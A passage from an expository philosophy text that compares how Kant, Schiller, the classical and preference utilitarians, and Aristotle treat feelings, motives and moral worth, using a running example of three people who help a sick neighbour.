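Moral feeling is the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure merely from being aware that an action agrees or conflicts with duty. Kant refuses to call it a moral sense, because a sense gives us knowledge of an object and moral feeling does not. Hume identified moral approval with a feeling, whereas Kant thinks that we judge by reason and the feeling follows.

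Our duty can only be to cultivate and strengthen moral feeling. A duty to acquire it would make no sense, because it would apply only to someone without moral feeling, and such a person could not be aware of any duty.

Kant believes that everyone has some moral feeling. A person with none would be "morally dead", and his humanity would dissolve into mere animality. A wicked person feels the demands of duty and disregards them, but a morally dead person would not feel them at all. It seems to follow that if morally dead people exist, they have no duties and we cannot blame them for anything they do. Kant avoids this result only by denying that such people exist, and experience might prove him wrong.

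Similarly, Kant argues that there can be no duty to have a conscience, since that would be a duty to recognise duties. When we say that a man has no conscience, we mean that he ignores it. Kant also claims that a conscience cannot err. People are often wrong about what their duty is, but he thinks they cannot be wrong about whether they have compared their conduct with their own judgement of what duty requires. On this account, Huckleberry Finn was wrong to believe that he shouldn't help Jim, but his conscience correctly registered that he was acting against that belief.

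Similarly, we must already feel respect for the law to recognise a duty to respect ourselves. On love, Kant repeats that our duty is to help people, not to feel affection for them, and adds that someone who often helps them successfully will end up loving them. But if love grows out of helping people, it is hard to see why Kant counts it among the things we need before we can have duties. Perhaps he means only that we must be capable of love.

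The list also seems to conflict with the *Critique*, where Kant denied that any feeling inclines us to morality before we are aware of the law. Kolomý (2022), in *Kant on Moral Feeling and Respect*, also notes that Kant treats moral feeling and respect as two predispositions in the later work, whereas he had earlier explained moral feeling as the feeling of respect. The apparent conflict over timing is easier to resolve, because a capacity can come before the feeling it makes possible, just as people are ticklish before anyone tickles them.

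### The duty of sympathy

Later in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, in a part included in the English selection *The Metaphysic of Ethics*, Kant says that nature has made us able to share other people's joys and sorrows, and that we have a duty to use this ability to help them. The duty covers only free sympathy, which depends on the will and involves communicating our feelings to one another, and not the unfree kind, which spreads between people like warmth or a disease.

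Kant admires the Stoic who wanted a friend in order to have someone to rescue from poverty or sickness, but who said, when his friend was past rescuing, that it was no concern of his. If I share a friend's grief but can do nothing about its cause, two people suffer instead of one. Kant thinks nobody can have a duty to add to the suffering in the world, so nobody can have a duty to act out of pity. But sharing grief may itself help, since a dying man may bear his illness better if someone grieves with him. Kant could accept that case, because the grief would do some good.

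Kant thinks we have an indirect duty to cultivate our sympathetic feelings. This means seeking out the places where poor people live, and not avoiding sickrooms or debtors' prisons to escape the painful sympathy we might feel there. He says nature gave us this feeling to prompt us to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish. He has in mind people like the reluctant helper, who dislikes sickrooms. The unmoved helper's visit still has moral worth, but she is also neglecting a duty if she has made no effort to develop her sympathy.

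Kant's remark about what sympathy can accomplish causes trouble for his account of moral worth. If sympathy brought someone to the bedside when the thought of duty would not have, the visit has legality but no moral worth. In the *Critique* he had called it dangerous to let other motives cooperate with the moral law. *Kant and Schiller on the Harmony between Reason and Sensibility* (Pinzan, 2025) discusses Nancy Sherman's view that sympathy is a second-best motive that stands in until a person's reason is strong enough. Pinzan accepts this but adds that sympathy prompts us to think about situations that may call for help, and that even morally mature people need feelings of this kind, because Kant associates duties such as beneficence and gratitude with particular emotional dispositions.

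This largely removes the difficulty. Someone can visit sickrooms out of duty, because he ought to stay open to other people's needs, and his sympathy can then help him notice that the patient is frightened as well as hungry. Kant also says that we cannot benefit other adults by following our own idea of their happiness, and have to learn what they want. That would be hard for someone who felt nothing for them. But he describes sympathy as an impulse to act and does not say that it informs us of anything, so this reading goes somewhat beyond what he wrote.

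### Affects, passions and apathy

Many of Kant's warnings about emotion concern what he calls affects and passions. An affect is a feeling, such as a burst of resentment, that comes before reflection and makes it difficult or impossible. A passion is a desire that has grown into a lasting inclination, such as hatred. Thomas Abbott's English version translates "affects" as "emotions", which makes Kant seem to condemn emotion in general.

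Kant thinks a calm passion is worse than a violent affect. An affect is childish and weak, but it soon passes, and even people with the best of wills can have one. A passion leaves a person calm enough to think, so he broods and builds principles around what he wants. If the glad helper loses her temper when her neighbour refuses his medicine, she shows a lack of virtue. Another neighbour who has hated the sick man for years and worked out why he deserves no help has what Kant calls a true vice.

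Kant says that virtue requires apathy, but admits that the word has a bad reputation because people take it to mean having no feelings and so not caring about anything. By moral apathy he means freedom from affects. A person with moral apathy still has feelings, but they do not govern him, because his respect for the law is stronger than all of them together. Kant applies this even to enthusiasm for what is good, which he compares to the apparent strength of a patient with a fever, because it is brief and leaves exhaustion behind. In moral health the mind is at rest and firmly resolved to act on the law. The unmoved helper's lack of warmth is therefore not moral apathy, since she may simply have no strong feelings to govern.

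### Are the inclinations a burden?

Kant's remarks about inclinations in general are harder to reconcile. In the *Groundwork* he writes that inclinations, as sources of need, are so far from having absolute worth that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of them. But in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) he writes that natural inclinations are good in themselves, and that wanting to eradicate them would be futile, harmful and blameworthy.

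The two passages answer different questions. In the *Groundwork* Kant looks for something whose worth does not depend on anything else, and argues that persons have such worth and the objects of inclination do not. In the *Religion* he looks for the source of evil, and criticises the Stoics for finding it in the inclinations. Pinzan emphasises this second point. He argues that Kant fears self-conceit, in which a person freely chooses to put inclination above the law, and has no objection to self-love as such. On this reading inclinations can be innocent and still lack absolute worth.

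The passages need not contradict each other about the wish to be rid of inclinations. Someone can wish that she never needed sleep and still think it would be foolish and harmful to try to do without it. Kant's attitude to inclination does differ between the passages, but he did not simply become friendlier to it over time. In unpublished notes for the *Religion*, which Pinzan quotes, he writes that our sensible nature must not work as an ally and must submit to the "despotism of the categorical imperative" (the categorical imperative is his name for the unconditional command of morality). He seems to have been thinking of Schiller.

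### Schiller's objection and Kant's reply

The poet and dramatist Schiller made his joke about despising one's friends in two couplets from the 1790s. A man who gladly helps his friends worries that he is not virtuous, because he acts from inclination. He is told that he must learn to despise them and then do with disgust what duty commands. Schiller's essay *On Grace and Dignity* (1793) is more serious and much closer to Kant. He agrees with Kant that reason determines our duties and that inclination cannot confirm them.

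Winegar argues in *An Unfamiliar and Positive Law* that Schiller objected to what it would be like to live by Kant's theory, and never thought Kant had forbidden people to enjoy doing their duty. Schiller thought that if people must always act out of respect, and may not follow even their noblest feelings, the law will feel like a foreign ruler's command, even though they know it comes from their own reason. He said such a person was like a monarchy in which reason rules over feeling, while someone who follows every impulse was like mob rule. He wanted a third condition in which reason and feeling agree.

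A person in this condition has what Schiller calls a beautiful soul. She has educated her feelings so well that she can let them guide her without fear of going wrong, which takes more than a pleasant temperament. In a letter of 1793 Schiller describes a traveller who finds a wounded man, puts down his own load and offers to carry him to the next village. When the man asks what will become of the load, the traveller answers that he doesn't know and hardly cares. He knows that the man needs help and that he is obliged to give it. He acts because it is his duty, but without struggle. Schiller thought that inner struggle shows in how people move, so that only someone like this can act gracefully.

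Schiller gives the beautiful soul no moral credit for individual acts, because satisfying an impulse never earns credit. Only her character as a whole has moral worth. He would therefore agree with Kant that the glad helper's visit has no moral worth if she went out of inclination, and his view is close to Simmons's distinction between the worth of an act and the worth of a person. He also admits that nobody can be a beautiful soul all the time. In Frederick Beiser's example, a father whose duty is to send his son to certain death in a war cannot do it gladly. He can only master his grief, and Schiller calls the outward expression of that mastery dignity.

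Kant replied in a footnote added to the second edition of the *Religion*. He grants that he cannot associate grace with the concept of duty, because duty commands unconditionally. But he says the law inspires awe, not dread. Because the master who commands us is within us, this awe becomes a feeling of the sublimity of our own vocation, which "enraptures us more than any beauty". He adds that a cheerful heart is the sign of genuine virtue, and that someone who obeys in fear and dejection secretly hates the law.

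Recent commentators have emphasised the cheerful heart, but Winegar argues that the feeling of sublimity matters more, because people can enjoy doing their duty only if they do not already resent it. We can feel the sublimity of the moral law just by thinking of it as our own, even if we have not yet managed to obey it, so Kant can explain how people begin to develop better feelings. Schiller has more difficulty explaining this. On his account, people seem bound to feel tyrannised by the law until they have acquired an inclination to duty, and it is unclear how anyone who hates the law would acquire one.

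Kant also doubted that anyone could be attracted to duty as such. According to a student's notes on his lectures, he said that we would do many things if we did not have to do them from duty. In the *Critique* Kant had argued that a being who liked doing everything the moral law requires would never be tempted to do otherwise. Such a being would be holy. Human beings can approach holiness but never reach it, because their desires have physical causes and do not by themselves agree with the moral law.

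These replies show that moral constraint need not feel like slavery and that nobody's feelings will ever be perfect, but they do not explain why someone whose feelings have become reliable should not follow them, at least on ordinary occasions.

According to Pinzan, Anne Margaret Baxley (2010) contrasts a suppression model of virtue in Kant with a harmony model in Schiller. She does not think Kant was an ascetic, and she finds an important place for feelings in his ethics. But because Kant defines virtue as strength in mastering inclinations that may resist, she concludes that only Schiller asks for reason and feeling to be united. Pinzan replies that Kant asks for more than virtue. For Kant, the complete good is virtue together with happiness, and a good character requires gradually reforming how a person feels as well as how they think.

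The point about character is the stronger of the two. The union of virtue and happiness does not guarantee harmony between reason and feeling, because someone could be both virtuous and happy and still have to overrule some of his inclinations every day. But if Kant wants people to reform their feelings, he wants them to do more than suppress them.

Pinzan concedes that Schiller and Kant still disagree on one point. Schiller lets an educated feeling determine what a person does, whereas Kant always leaves the final decision to reason, however easy and pleasant duty has become. Pinzan suggests that a Kantian could accept Schiller's view here, though he admits that this would depart from Kant's texts. Kant distrusted feeling because it agrees with duty only by accident. But if a person's reason has shaped her sympathy over many years, the agreement is no longer an accident, and Pinzan thinks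 that in acting from sympathy she would also be acting from duty.

Whether this works depends on how thoroughly reason has shaped the feeling. Suppose the glad helper has educated her sympathy in this way, and her neighbour begs her to get him the second box of painkillers. If she merely feels sorry for him, she will still be tempted to lie to the pharmacist. But if her sympathy has changed so much that lying for him no longer seems kind, it already includes a judgement about what is permissible, and Kant would have much less reason to object to her following it.

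## How can utilitarians value feelings above all and still ignore motives?

For the classical utilitarians, a motive is a cause of an act and, like any other cause, matters for its effects. They can therefore think that only a kind of feeling is good in itself, and also that visiting a sick neighbour is right whatever the visitor's motive.

### Pleasure as the only good

Bentham begins *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by declaring that nature has put us under "two sovereign masters", pain and pleasure. He thought they determine what we will do and show what we ought to do. An act conforms to his principle of utility if it tends to add more to the happiness of the community than it takes away. A community is only a collection of people, so its interest is the sum of theirs.

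Bentham made no exception for cruel pleasures. He wrote that even the pleasure the vilest criminal takes in his crime would not be bad if it stood alone. But the crime always causes far more pain than pleasure, and Bentham thought this was sufficient reason to punish it.

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), agrees that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, but he thinks some kinds of pleasure are better than others. He counts one pleasure as more desirable than another if nearly everyone who has experienced both clearly prefers it, and not because they feel they ought to. He expects such people to rank the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling far above those of mere sensation. Critics have asked what makes a higher pleasure better if it isn't more pleasant. If it is better because it is nobler, then nobility, as well as pleasure, seems to be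 desirable as an end.

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), argued that only states of consciousness are ultimately desirable. He asked readers to separate a person's relations to the world, such as knowing the truth, from the experiences that accompany and result from them. He thought that, on reflection, only the experiences seem worth having for their own sake. As Shaver (2008) points out in *Sidgwick on Virtue*, this implies that virtue is not good in itself, and many readers found Sidgwick's arguments wholly unpersuasive. If the glad helper's kindness made no difference to what anyone ever felt, Sidgwick would have to say that it added nothing to the value of the evening.

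### Adding up the three visits

Bentham lists seven things that determine how much a pleasure or pain counts. Four are its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Two others strictly belong to the act that causes the feeling. These are fecundity, the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. The last is extent, the number of people affected. To assess an act, Bentham takes one person, adds up the immediate and later pleasures it brings her, and subtracts the pains. He then repeats this for everyone else affected and combines the results.

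We can apply this to the three helpers with invented numbers. One unit is a slight pleasure that lasts an hour, and pains count as negative. The meal and the company give the neighbour pleasure of intensity three for four hours, or 12 units. The medicine has a 50% chance of sparing him a bad night of −8 units, so it adds another 4. He gains 16 units whoever comes. Each helper spends two hours on the visit. The glad helper enjoys them at intensity two, the reluctant helper finds them slightly unpleasant, and the unmoved helper feels neither pleasure nor pain.

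| Visit | Neighbour | Helper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glad helper | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Reluctant helper | 16 | −2 | 14 |
| Unmoved helper | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Unmoved helper, if the neighbour notices her coldness | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Whether the visits were right also depends on what else each helper could have done. If each of them would have had 3 units of enjoyment at home, and the neighbour's evening alone counts as zero, then all three did the right thing.

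In the last row, the neighbour sees that the unmoved helper feels nothing for him and concludes that he is a burden. He loses 3 units an hour for two hours, and there is a 50% chance that he will go without help tomorrow rather than ask for it, which would lose him another 8. Together these reduce the value of the visit by 10 units, though it is still better than leaving him alone. But if she could have hidden her coldness with an effort that took 1 unit from her, the friendlier visit would have been worth 15, so visiting him coldly was wrong. The sincerity of her friendliness doesn't affect this calculation unless he was likely to notice that she was pretending.

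In practice nobody has such numbers. Sidgwick assumed that a pain cancels out an equal amount of pleasure. Mill doubted that pleasures and pains are of one kind, and thought only the judgement of experienced people could settle whether a particular pleasure is worth a particular pain. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through the whole process before every moral judgement or law, but he thought people should keep it in view, and that the closer they came to following it, the more exact they would be.

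### Counting satisfied desires instead

John Harsanyi's *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) defends a preference-based utilitarianism. Harsanyi, an economist, objects that the older utilitarians relied on outdated psychology. When he gives a friend a present, he says, his main purpose is to please the friend, not himself, and someone who wants to solve a problem may care more about solving it than about how solving it will feel. This is a good objection to Bentham's claim that pleasure and pain determine everything we do. It does not affect Sidgwick, who saw no necessary connection between the theory that people always seek their own pleasure and any theory about what they ought to seek.

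Harsanyi has a better argument, based on what he calls preference autonomy, the principle that the final test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants. Suppose the neighbour badly wants someone to look after his late wife's roses. The glad helper waters them while the neighbour is asleep, and he never finds out. Bentham's view implies that this did nothing for the neighbour, while Harsanyi's implies that it was good for him because he got something he wanted.

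But people want many things that seem to have no claim on anyone's help. Harsanyi begins by setting aside wants that depend on mistakes. A person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotions that prevent rational choice. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in the best state of mind for choosing. If the neighbour refuses his medicine because he wrongly thinks it is poisonous, his true preference may be to take it. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that this makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. Harsanyi measures how much people want things by the risks they would take to get them, but then leaves out choices that seem rash or overexcited.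 The danger to liberty is that officials could override what people want by claiming to know what they would want if they were calmer.

Harsanyi also excludes true preferences that express sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argues that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person could never oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. Harsanyi still counts the malicious person as a member of the moral community and excludes only the hostile part of his personality.

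J. J. C. Smart, whom Harsanyi cites for the contrary view, imagined a universe with only one conscious being, a sadist who wrongly believes that others are in torment and delights in the thought. Smart preferred this universe to one in which the same being grieved over the imaginary victims, since the sadist is happy and can harm nobody. Most people will probably side with Harsanyi about real sadists. But if goodwill decides which desires count, then his theory rests on sympathy as well as on satisfying desires.

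The economist Yew-Kwang Ng would leave out benevolent preferences too, and consider only how concern for others affects a person's own welfare. One reason to leave them out is that counting them would give popular people a much stronger claim to treatment. If two equally sick people needed the last hospital bed, and one had fifty friends who wanted him to get it, all those wishes would count in his favor. Ng would still count the friends' relief or distress, but would not count their wishes separately.

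Desires can also shrink to fit what people can get. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only satisfied desires matter, the fox loses nothing by going without. The neighbour might likewise have been poor and alone for so long that he no longer wants company or a hot meal. Correcting his mistakes may not help. He may know all the facts and reason calmly, but have stopped wanting these things because wanting them was painful.

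Hedonists can at least point out that he might enjoy the meal once it came. But people also learn to be content with very little, so counting pleasures does not fully solve the problem. Mill noticed that people lose their higher aspirations when they lack the time or opportunity to pursue them, and take to inferior pleasures because these are the only ones they can get or still enjoy. He would ask people who have known both ways of life which is better. This seems the right approach, but it lets other people's experience overrule what the deprived person now wants, which is hard to reconcile with preference autonomy.

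### Why approval and disgust do not show what is right

Bentham thought morality was about feelings, but he rejected using our feelings of approval and disgust to decide what is right. He called this practice the principle of sympathy and antipathy. People who follow it approve or condemn an act merely because they feel disposed to, and treat that reaction as a sufficient reason. In criminal law, he said, the principle amounts to "punish as you hate". He thought it was a principle only in name, because a real principle would guide our feelings by something outside them.

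Bentham argues that anyone who relies on such feelings is a despot if he makes them the standard for everyone. If he makes them the standard only for himself, there are as many standards as people, and an act can be right today and wrong tomorrow although nothing about it has changed. Once one person has said "I like this" and another "I don't like it", they have nothing left to discuss.

Bentham conceded that our feelings probably agree with utility more often than not, since people tend to hate what harms them. When feelings and utility disagree, the feelings are usually too severe, because any difference of taste or opinion can arouse hatred. In an essay of about 1785, which he did not publish, he argued that laws against sex between men rested on antipathy rather than on any harm it did. Feelings can also be too lenient when the harm is remote. A man who suffers under a new tax may never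 connect it with the neighbour who evaded the old one. Even when hatred leads someone to do a good thing, such as reporting a thief, Bentham thought the hatred only explains why he did it, while the act's usefulness justifies it.

In his early essay *Remarks on Bentham's Philosophy* (1833), Mill complains that this argument was unfair to Bentham's opponents, because no serious philosopher had thought that his private feelings must be right, with no need to compare them with an external standard. Hume, for example, had said that we correct our sympathies by taking a general point of view. Bentham's argument works well against unexamined reactions but much less well against feelings corrected in this way.

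Bentham also relied on a sentiment. In a note he describes the principle of utility as "a sentiment of approbation" directed at the usefulness of acts, and he says that nobody can prove the principle, because we use it to prove everything else. His opponents could ask why this sentiment should have authority when theirs do not. His best answer is probably that people who share it can investigate whether an act hurt anyone, whereas disgust alone gives them nothing to investigate.

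Disgust raises a further difficulty because it is unpleasant, and Bentham counts every displeasure. If a harmless practice disgusted enough people, their displeasure could outweigh the pleasure of those who enjoyed it. Their disgust could then help to make the practice wrong, even though it would not show that the practice was wrong. Harsanyi's exclusion would remove this problem only where the disgust amounts to ill will.

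### Motive, intention and the worth of the agent

Bentham thought that every motive is the prospect of gaining pleasure or avoiding pain. Since both are good, he concluded that no kind of motive is bad in itself. In his example, a boy reads an improving book, spins a top and lets a mad ox loose in a crowd. We would call his motive good in the first case and abominable in the last, but it may have been curiosity in all three. Words such as "avarice" and "piety" make this hard to see because they combine the name of a motive with a verdict on it.

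Some motives still lead to good results more often than others. Bentham ranks goodwill highest, followed by love of reputation, which works less well when nobody is likely to find out what we did. Goodwill towards a few people can still do harm if we forget everyone else, and he thinks the law should punish an injustice done for a father or son as severely as one done for oneself. On his account, the glad helper could go wrong in this way if her neighbour begged her to lie to the pharmacist. Her affection for him might be good, but she might not think about the people whom the rules on painkillers protect.

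Mill says that the motive has nothing to do with whether an act is right, although it has much to do with the worth of the person. Someone who saves a drowning man does the right thing whether he acts from duty or hopes for payment. The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected that the motive can stop a rescue from being right. He gave the example of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him, and who saves the man from drowning in order to torture him.

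Mill replied in a footnote that Davies had confused motive with intention. An intention is what a person wills to do, and a motive is the feeling that makes him will it. The tyrant intends to rescue his enemy and then torture him, so the rescue is only the first step in an act far worse than leaving the man to drown. A person who rescues someone for money and a person who does it from duty intend the same rescue. A difference in motive that doesn't change what someone does doesn't change the morality of the act. It still affects what we should think of the person, especially if it reveals a habitual disposition likely to lead to useful or harmful acts.

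This answers Davies but creates another problem. Suppose the tyrant's enemy escapes as soon as he reaches the shore. The rescue then has good results, yet Mill writes in the same footnote that the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention. He can reconcile this with utilitarianism if acts are judged by the consequences a person could foresee, as he had put it in 1838. On that view the tyrant still acted wrongly, because his enemy escaped only by luck.

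Like Kant, Mill therefore separates the rightness of an act from the credit a person deserves for it. But he judges that credit by the conduct the person's disposition is likely to produce, not by whether the person acted from duty. Mill would think well of a warm heart if it generally led people to treat others well, but he refused to call any disposition good, however attractive, if it tended mainly to produce bad conduct.

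### Does utilitarianism make people cold?

Critics in Mill's time complained that utilitarians became cold and unsympathetic because they considered only the consequences of acts and not the personal qualities behind them. William Godwin, who thought it right to save a more useful stranger before one's own mother, had helped to give them this reputation. Mill answers that no moral standard makes an act right because a kind or brave person did it. Those qualities matter when we assess people, and utilitarians can value many things in people besides their doing what is right.

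He admits that some utilitarians pay too little attention to whatever else makes a person lovable or admirable. He says this is because they have developed their moral feelings but not their sympathies or their appreciation of art, and that other moralists make the same mistake.

Mill had once said this about Bentham in particular. In 1838, some years after a breakdown that had convinced him of the importance of feeling, he wrote that we can judge any act in three ways. We can ask whether it is right, which depends on its foreseeable consequences. We can also ask whether it is beautiful, in the sense of admirable, and whether it is lovable, which both depend on the qualities it reveals in the person. His example is the Brutus who founded the Roman Republic and sentenced his own sons to death for conspiring against it. Mill thought this was right, and admirable for its patriotism and self-control,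 but not at all lovable. If one of the sons had joined the conspiracy out of affection for the other, that would have been lovable but neither right nor admirable.

According to Mill, sentimental people put beauty and lovableness above morality, and Bentham made the opposite mistake of ignoring both. Bentham could not bear to hear anyone speak of good or bad taste, because he thought it insolent to praise or condemn people for likings that did no good or harm. Mill replied that people's likings show whether they are gentle or rough, generous or sordid, sensitive or callous.

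So Mill can say that the unmoved helper did the right thing but is not very lovable. This answers the complaint that utilitarians can't express what is missing in her. Some critics will reply that her lack of feeling is a moral defect, not merely an unattractive trait. Mill can agree if her coldness makes her less likely to help people, but otherwise he can't count it as a moral fault.

### What makes an act right and how to decide

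Philosophers now distinguish between a standard of rightness, which is what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is how a person should think when choosing. The two can differ, just as someone who wants to fall asleep may do better by thinking about something else, although success still means falling asleep. The charge of coldness often overlooks this distinction by assuming that utilitarians must think about general happiness whenever they act.

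The classical utilitarians had already drawn the distinction in other words. Mill says that people who expect us always to act for the good of society confuse the rule of action with its motive. He thinks that ninety-nine hundredths of our actions come from motives other than duty, and rightly so if duty does not forbid them. Few people are ever in a position to benefit the public. Even the most virtuous person usually needs to think only of the individuals involved, except to make sure that helping them does not violate anyone else's rights.

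With that exception, Mill comes surprisingly close to Herman's reading of Kant, which lets a person act from affection as long as her sense of duty would stop her from doing wrong. The glad helper can think only about her neighbour until he asks her to lie. Mill would then want her to remember that lies weaken the trust people depend on, although he allowed exceptions, such as keeping bad news from someone dangerously ill.

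Mill also answers the objection that there is no time to calculate the effects of every act. He compares it to saying that nobody can live as a Christian because there is no time to read the whole Bible before each act. Throughout human history, people have been learning what helps and harms them, and ordinary moral rules preserve much of what they have learned. People can improve these rules, but they do not have to test each act from scratch.

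Sidgwick argues that universal happiness can be the ultimate standard even if universal benevolence is not the only right motive, or always the best one. If experience shows that people produce more happiness when they often act from other motives, such as affection for particular people, utilitarians should prefer those motives. Peter Railton later used a similar idea to defend friendship.

The best motives will therefore sometimes lead people to do things that are not best. Robert Adams described a man who loves cathedrals and stays too long at Chartres, so he misses dinner and has to drive at night, which he hates. If he had been someone who always left at the best moment, he would have enjoyed the cathedral less and been worse off overall. By the utilitarian standard he stayed too long, but he was right to love cathedrals as much as he did. Utilitarians who accept this must sometimes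 say that someone did the wrong thing from a motive they would not want that person to lose.

### Praise, blame and character

Praising someone is itself an act, so utilitarians can ask what good it does. Sidgwick argued that to say a quality deserves praise is to say that praising it is useful for producing more of it. The usefulness of praising a quality may differ from the usefulness of the quality itself. Self-love, for example, is useful, but people already have plenty of it, so there is little use in praising it. He also thought a disposition could be good in general even if it had bad results on a particular occasion.

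Sidgwick held that we can do our strict duty at any moment, but that some excellences of character are only partly and indirectly under our control. This resembles Kant's point that nobody can feel affection on command. Utilitarians can encourage warmth without claiming that someone who helped but felt nothing had a duty to feel it at the time.

More recent utilitarians and their allies disagree about how far to follow Sidgwick. Smart agreed with him that we should praise and blame people when doing so has good effects, even if this means praising some wrong acts and leaving others unblamed. Julia Driver defines a moral virtue as a character trait that systematically produces good consequences, so for her a virtue need not involve any particular feeling or intention. Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that whether blame is fitting depends on whether someone acted from ill will or indifference.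 He treats this as a separate question from whether blaming her would do any good.

Chappell's approach matches ordinary thinking better. If a dictator threatened to kill hostages unless we praised him, praising him would be useful, but he would not deserve it. Sidgwick's account of "deserving praise" seems to leave out this difference. To include it, utilitarians must accept a kind of assessment that does not depend on results, although they can still deny that it affects which acts are right.

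### The utilitarian verdict on the three helpers

All three helpers did the right thing if the only alternative was to leave the neighbour alone. Harsanyi would qualify this for the reluctant helper, because he thinks people value being free to choose and utilitarians should count this too. In the invented units, the reluctant helper's visit was worth 14 and his quiet evening 3, so he could permissibly have stayed at home only if his freedom to do so was worth at least 11.

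The glad helper's visit had the best outcome because she enjoyed it. The reluctant helper's visit had the worst, as long as nobody noticed the unmoved helper's coldness. For Kant, the reluctant helper's feelings took nothing away from the worth of what he did. For a classical utilitarian, his displeasure makes the outcome slightly worse, and it would be better if he could learn to enjoy helping.

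Which of them has the best character depends on what each would do on other occasions. The glad helper will probably visit this neighbour most often, but she might neglect one she disliked or lie for someone she loved. The reluctant helper might visit both neighbours, but he might also give up sooner, because every visit is an effort for him. The unmoved helper may be as reliable as either of them. But if she tends not to notice when people are frightened or lonely, she will miss many chances to help, so a utilitarian would want her to become more sympathetic.

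## Why does Aristotle make right feeling part of virtue?

Aristotle would want the unmoved helper to become more sympathetic even if this didn't change how much she helped people. He thinks people can feel and want things well or badly, just as they can act well or badly, and that being good includes doing all three well.

### Desires that can listen to reason

Early in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle looks for the human good in what human beings characteristically do, just as a good lyre player is one who plays well. Humans share growth with plants and perception with animals, so he settles on a life that follows reason. Living well means doing this well over a whole lifetime, which takes virtue.

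Aristotle then asks which parts of the soul reason can guide. It can't guide digestion or growth, which carry on during sleep. Desire can resist reason. In people who struggle with themselves, it pulls against what they think best, like a paralysed limb that swings left when its owner means to move it right. But people also advise, scold and encourage one another, and Aristotle takes this as evidence that reason can persuade desire. He says that desire listens to reason as we listen to a father or a friend, not as we follow a mathematical proof. In a continent person desire obeys reason, while in a temperate or brave person, he says, it speaks "with the same voice" as reason.

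Aristotle's basic reason for making feeling part of virtue is that he thinks reason can guide our desires. If it can, then a life in which we have to follow reason against our desires is going less well than it could. Many philosophers doubt Aristotle's claim that human beings have a characteristic activity that settles what is good for them, but they can still agree that desires respond to reasons and that it is better to have desires that do.

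Jozef Müller argues that virtue of character, for Aristotle, is a state of the non-rational part of the soul. On his reading, that part is rightly related to reason when it loves practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do. Müller thinks this explains how reason can have direct authority over non-rational desires.

Desire is also part of every choice, since Aristotle defines choice in Book 6 as desire that deliberation has shaped. The glad helper wants her neighbour to get well, works out that the pharmacy closes before the shops do, and so wants to go to the pharmacy first. For her choice to be good, her reasoning must be true and her desire right. Aristotle compares pursuing and avoiding with affirming and denying, so he thinks a desire can be wrong much as a belief can be false.

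Aristotle also says that thought by itself moves nothing. Hume held a similar view but concluded that no desire can be contrary to reason, whereas Aristotle concludes that a good person needs both good reasoning and good desires. The comparison with belief leaves a gap, because working out how to get what we want cannot show that we want the right things. Aristotle relies on a good upbringing to supply the right aims.

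### How much to feel, and about what

If desire can agree or disagree with reason, what people enjoy should reveal their character. In Book 2 Aristotle treats the pleasure or pain that accompanies an act as a sign of character. Someone who turns down a third glass of wine is temperate if they do so gladly, but not if they resent it. He adds that we do bad things because they are pleasant and avoid fine ones because they are painful, so nobody can be reliably good without enjoying and disliking the right things. He objects that some predecessors who defined virtue as freedom from feeling left out the qualifications "as we should" and "when we should".

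Aristotle still classes a virtue as a settled state concerned with choice, not as a feeling. He reasons that we feel anger and fear without choosing to, and that we praise or blame people for being angry in a certain way, not simply for being angry. A virtue lies in a mean relative to us, which reason determines as a person of practical wisdom would.

The mean lies between too much and too little, but not necessarily halfway. If ten pounds of food are too much for an athlete and two are too little, six is not necessarily the right amount for his trainer to order. It may be too little for Milo, the famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. The right amount of fear, anger, pity or pleasure likewise depends on the situation. We must also have these feelings at the right time, about the right things, toward the right people, for the right motive and in the right way. Aristotle's list of these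 conditions matters more than the word "mean", because it shows that he is not recommending mild feelings, since a terrible wrong may call for great anger.

Some feelings, such as spite and envy, have no right amount because they are bad by definition, as theft and murder are among actions. Aristotle says that choosing a particular woman or moment cannot make adultery right.

### Three responses to one insult

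Aristotle's fullest analysis of anger is in the *Rhetoric*, where he explains how speakers can rouse it. He defines anger as a painful impulse to take conspicuous revenge for a conspicuous and unjustified slight to ourselves or our friends. To slight someone is to treat them as unimportant, whether through contempt, spite or insolence. Contempt is thinking that someone does not matter, spite is frustrating their wishes for no gain of one's own, and insolence is shaming them for the pleasure of it. We are always angry with a particular person, never with humanity in general, and we feel some pleasure along with the pain because we look forward to getting even.

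These details explain much about who gets angry and when. We are angrier with friends than with strangers because we expect friends to treat us well. Mockery hurts most when it concerns a quality we suspect we lack. A sick man is angry with people who disregard his illness, so Aristotle could have predicted that the neighbour would snap at the unmoved helper if she seemed not to care that he was ill.

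Scholars disagree about whether an angry person must believe that someone has slighted him. The Greek word translated as "conspicuous" can also mean "apparent". Christof Rapp's *Judgemental and Non-Judgemental Accounts of Aristotelian Emotions* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes two camps. One holds that Aristotelian emotions rest on beliefs, which fits a book about how to persuade audiences. The other holds that they rest on *phantasia*, the capacity by which things appear to us in a certain way. Aristotle says that animals have emotions, though on his view they probably lack beliefs. Giles Pearson concludes that several kinds of mental state can underlie an emotion. This is probably the safest reading, and it matters for virtue. An explanation should end anger that is based on a belief, but if something can still look like an insult after we have accepted that it wasn't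 one, we also need to change how things look to us.

Suppose three friends of the sick neighbour each collect his prescription on a different day. Each time, the clerk reads out his name and tells the queue that the old man isn't ill, just desperate for attention. The clerk gains nothing but a laugh, so this is insolence.

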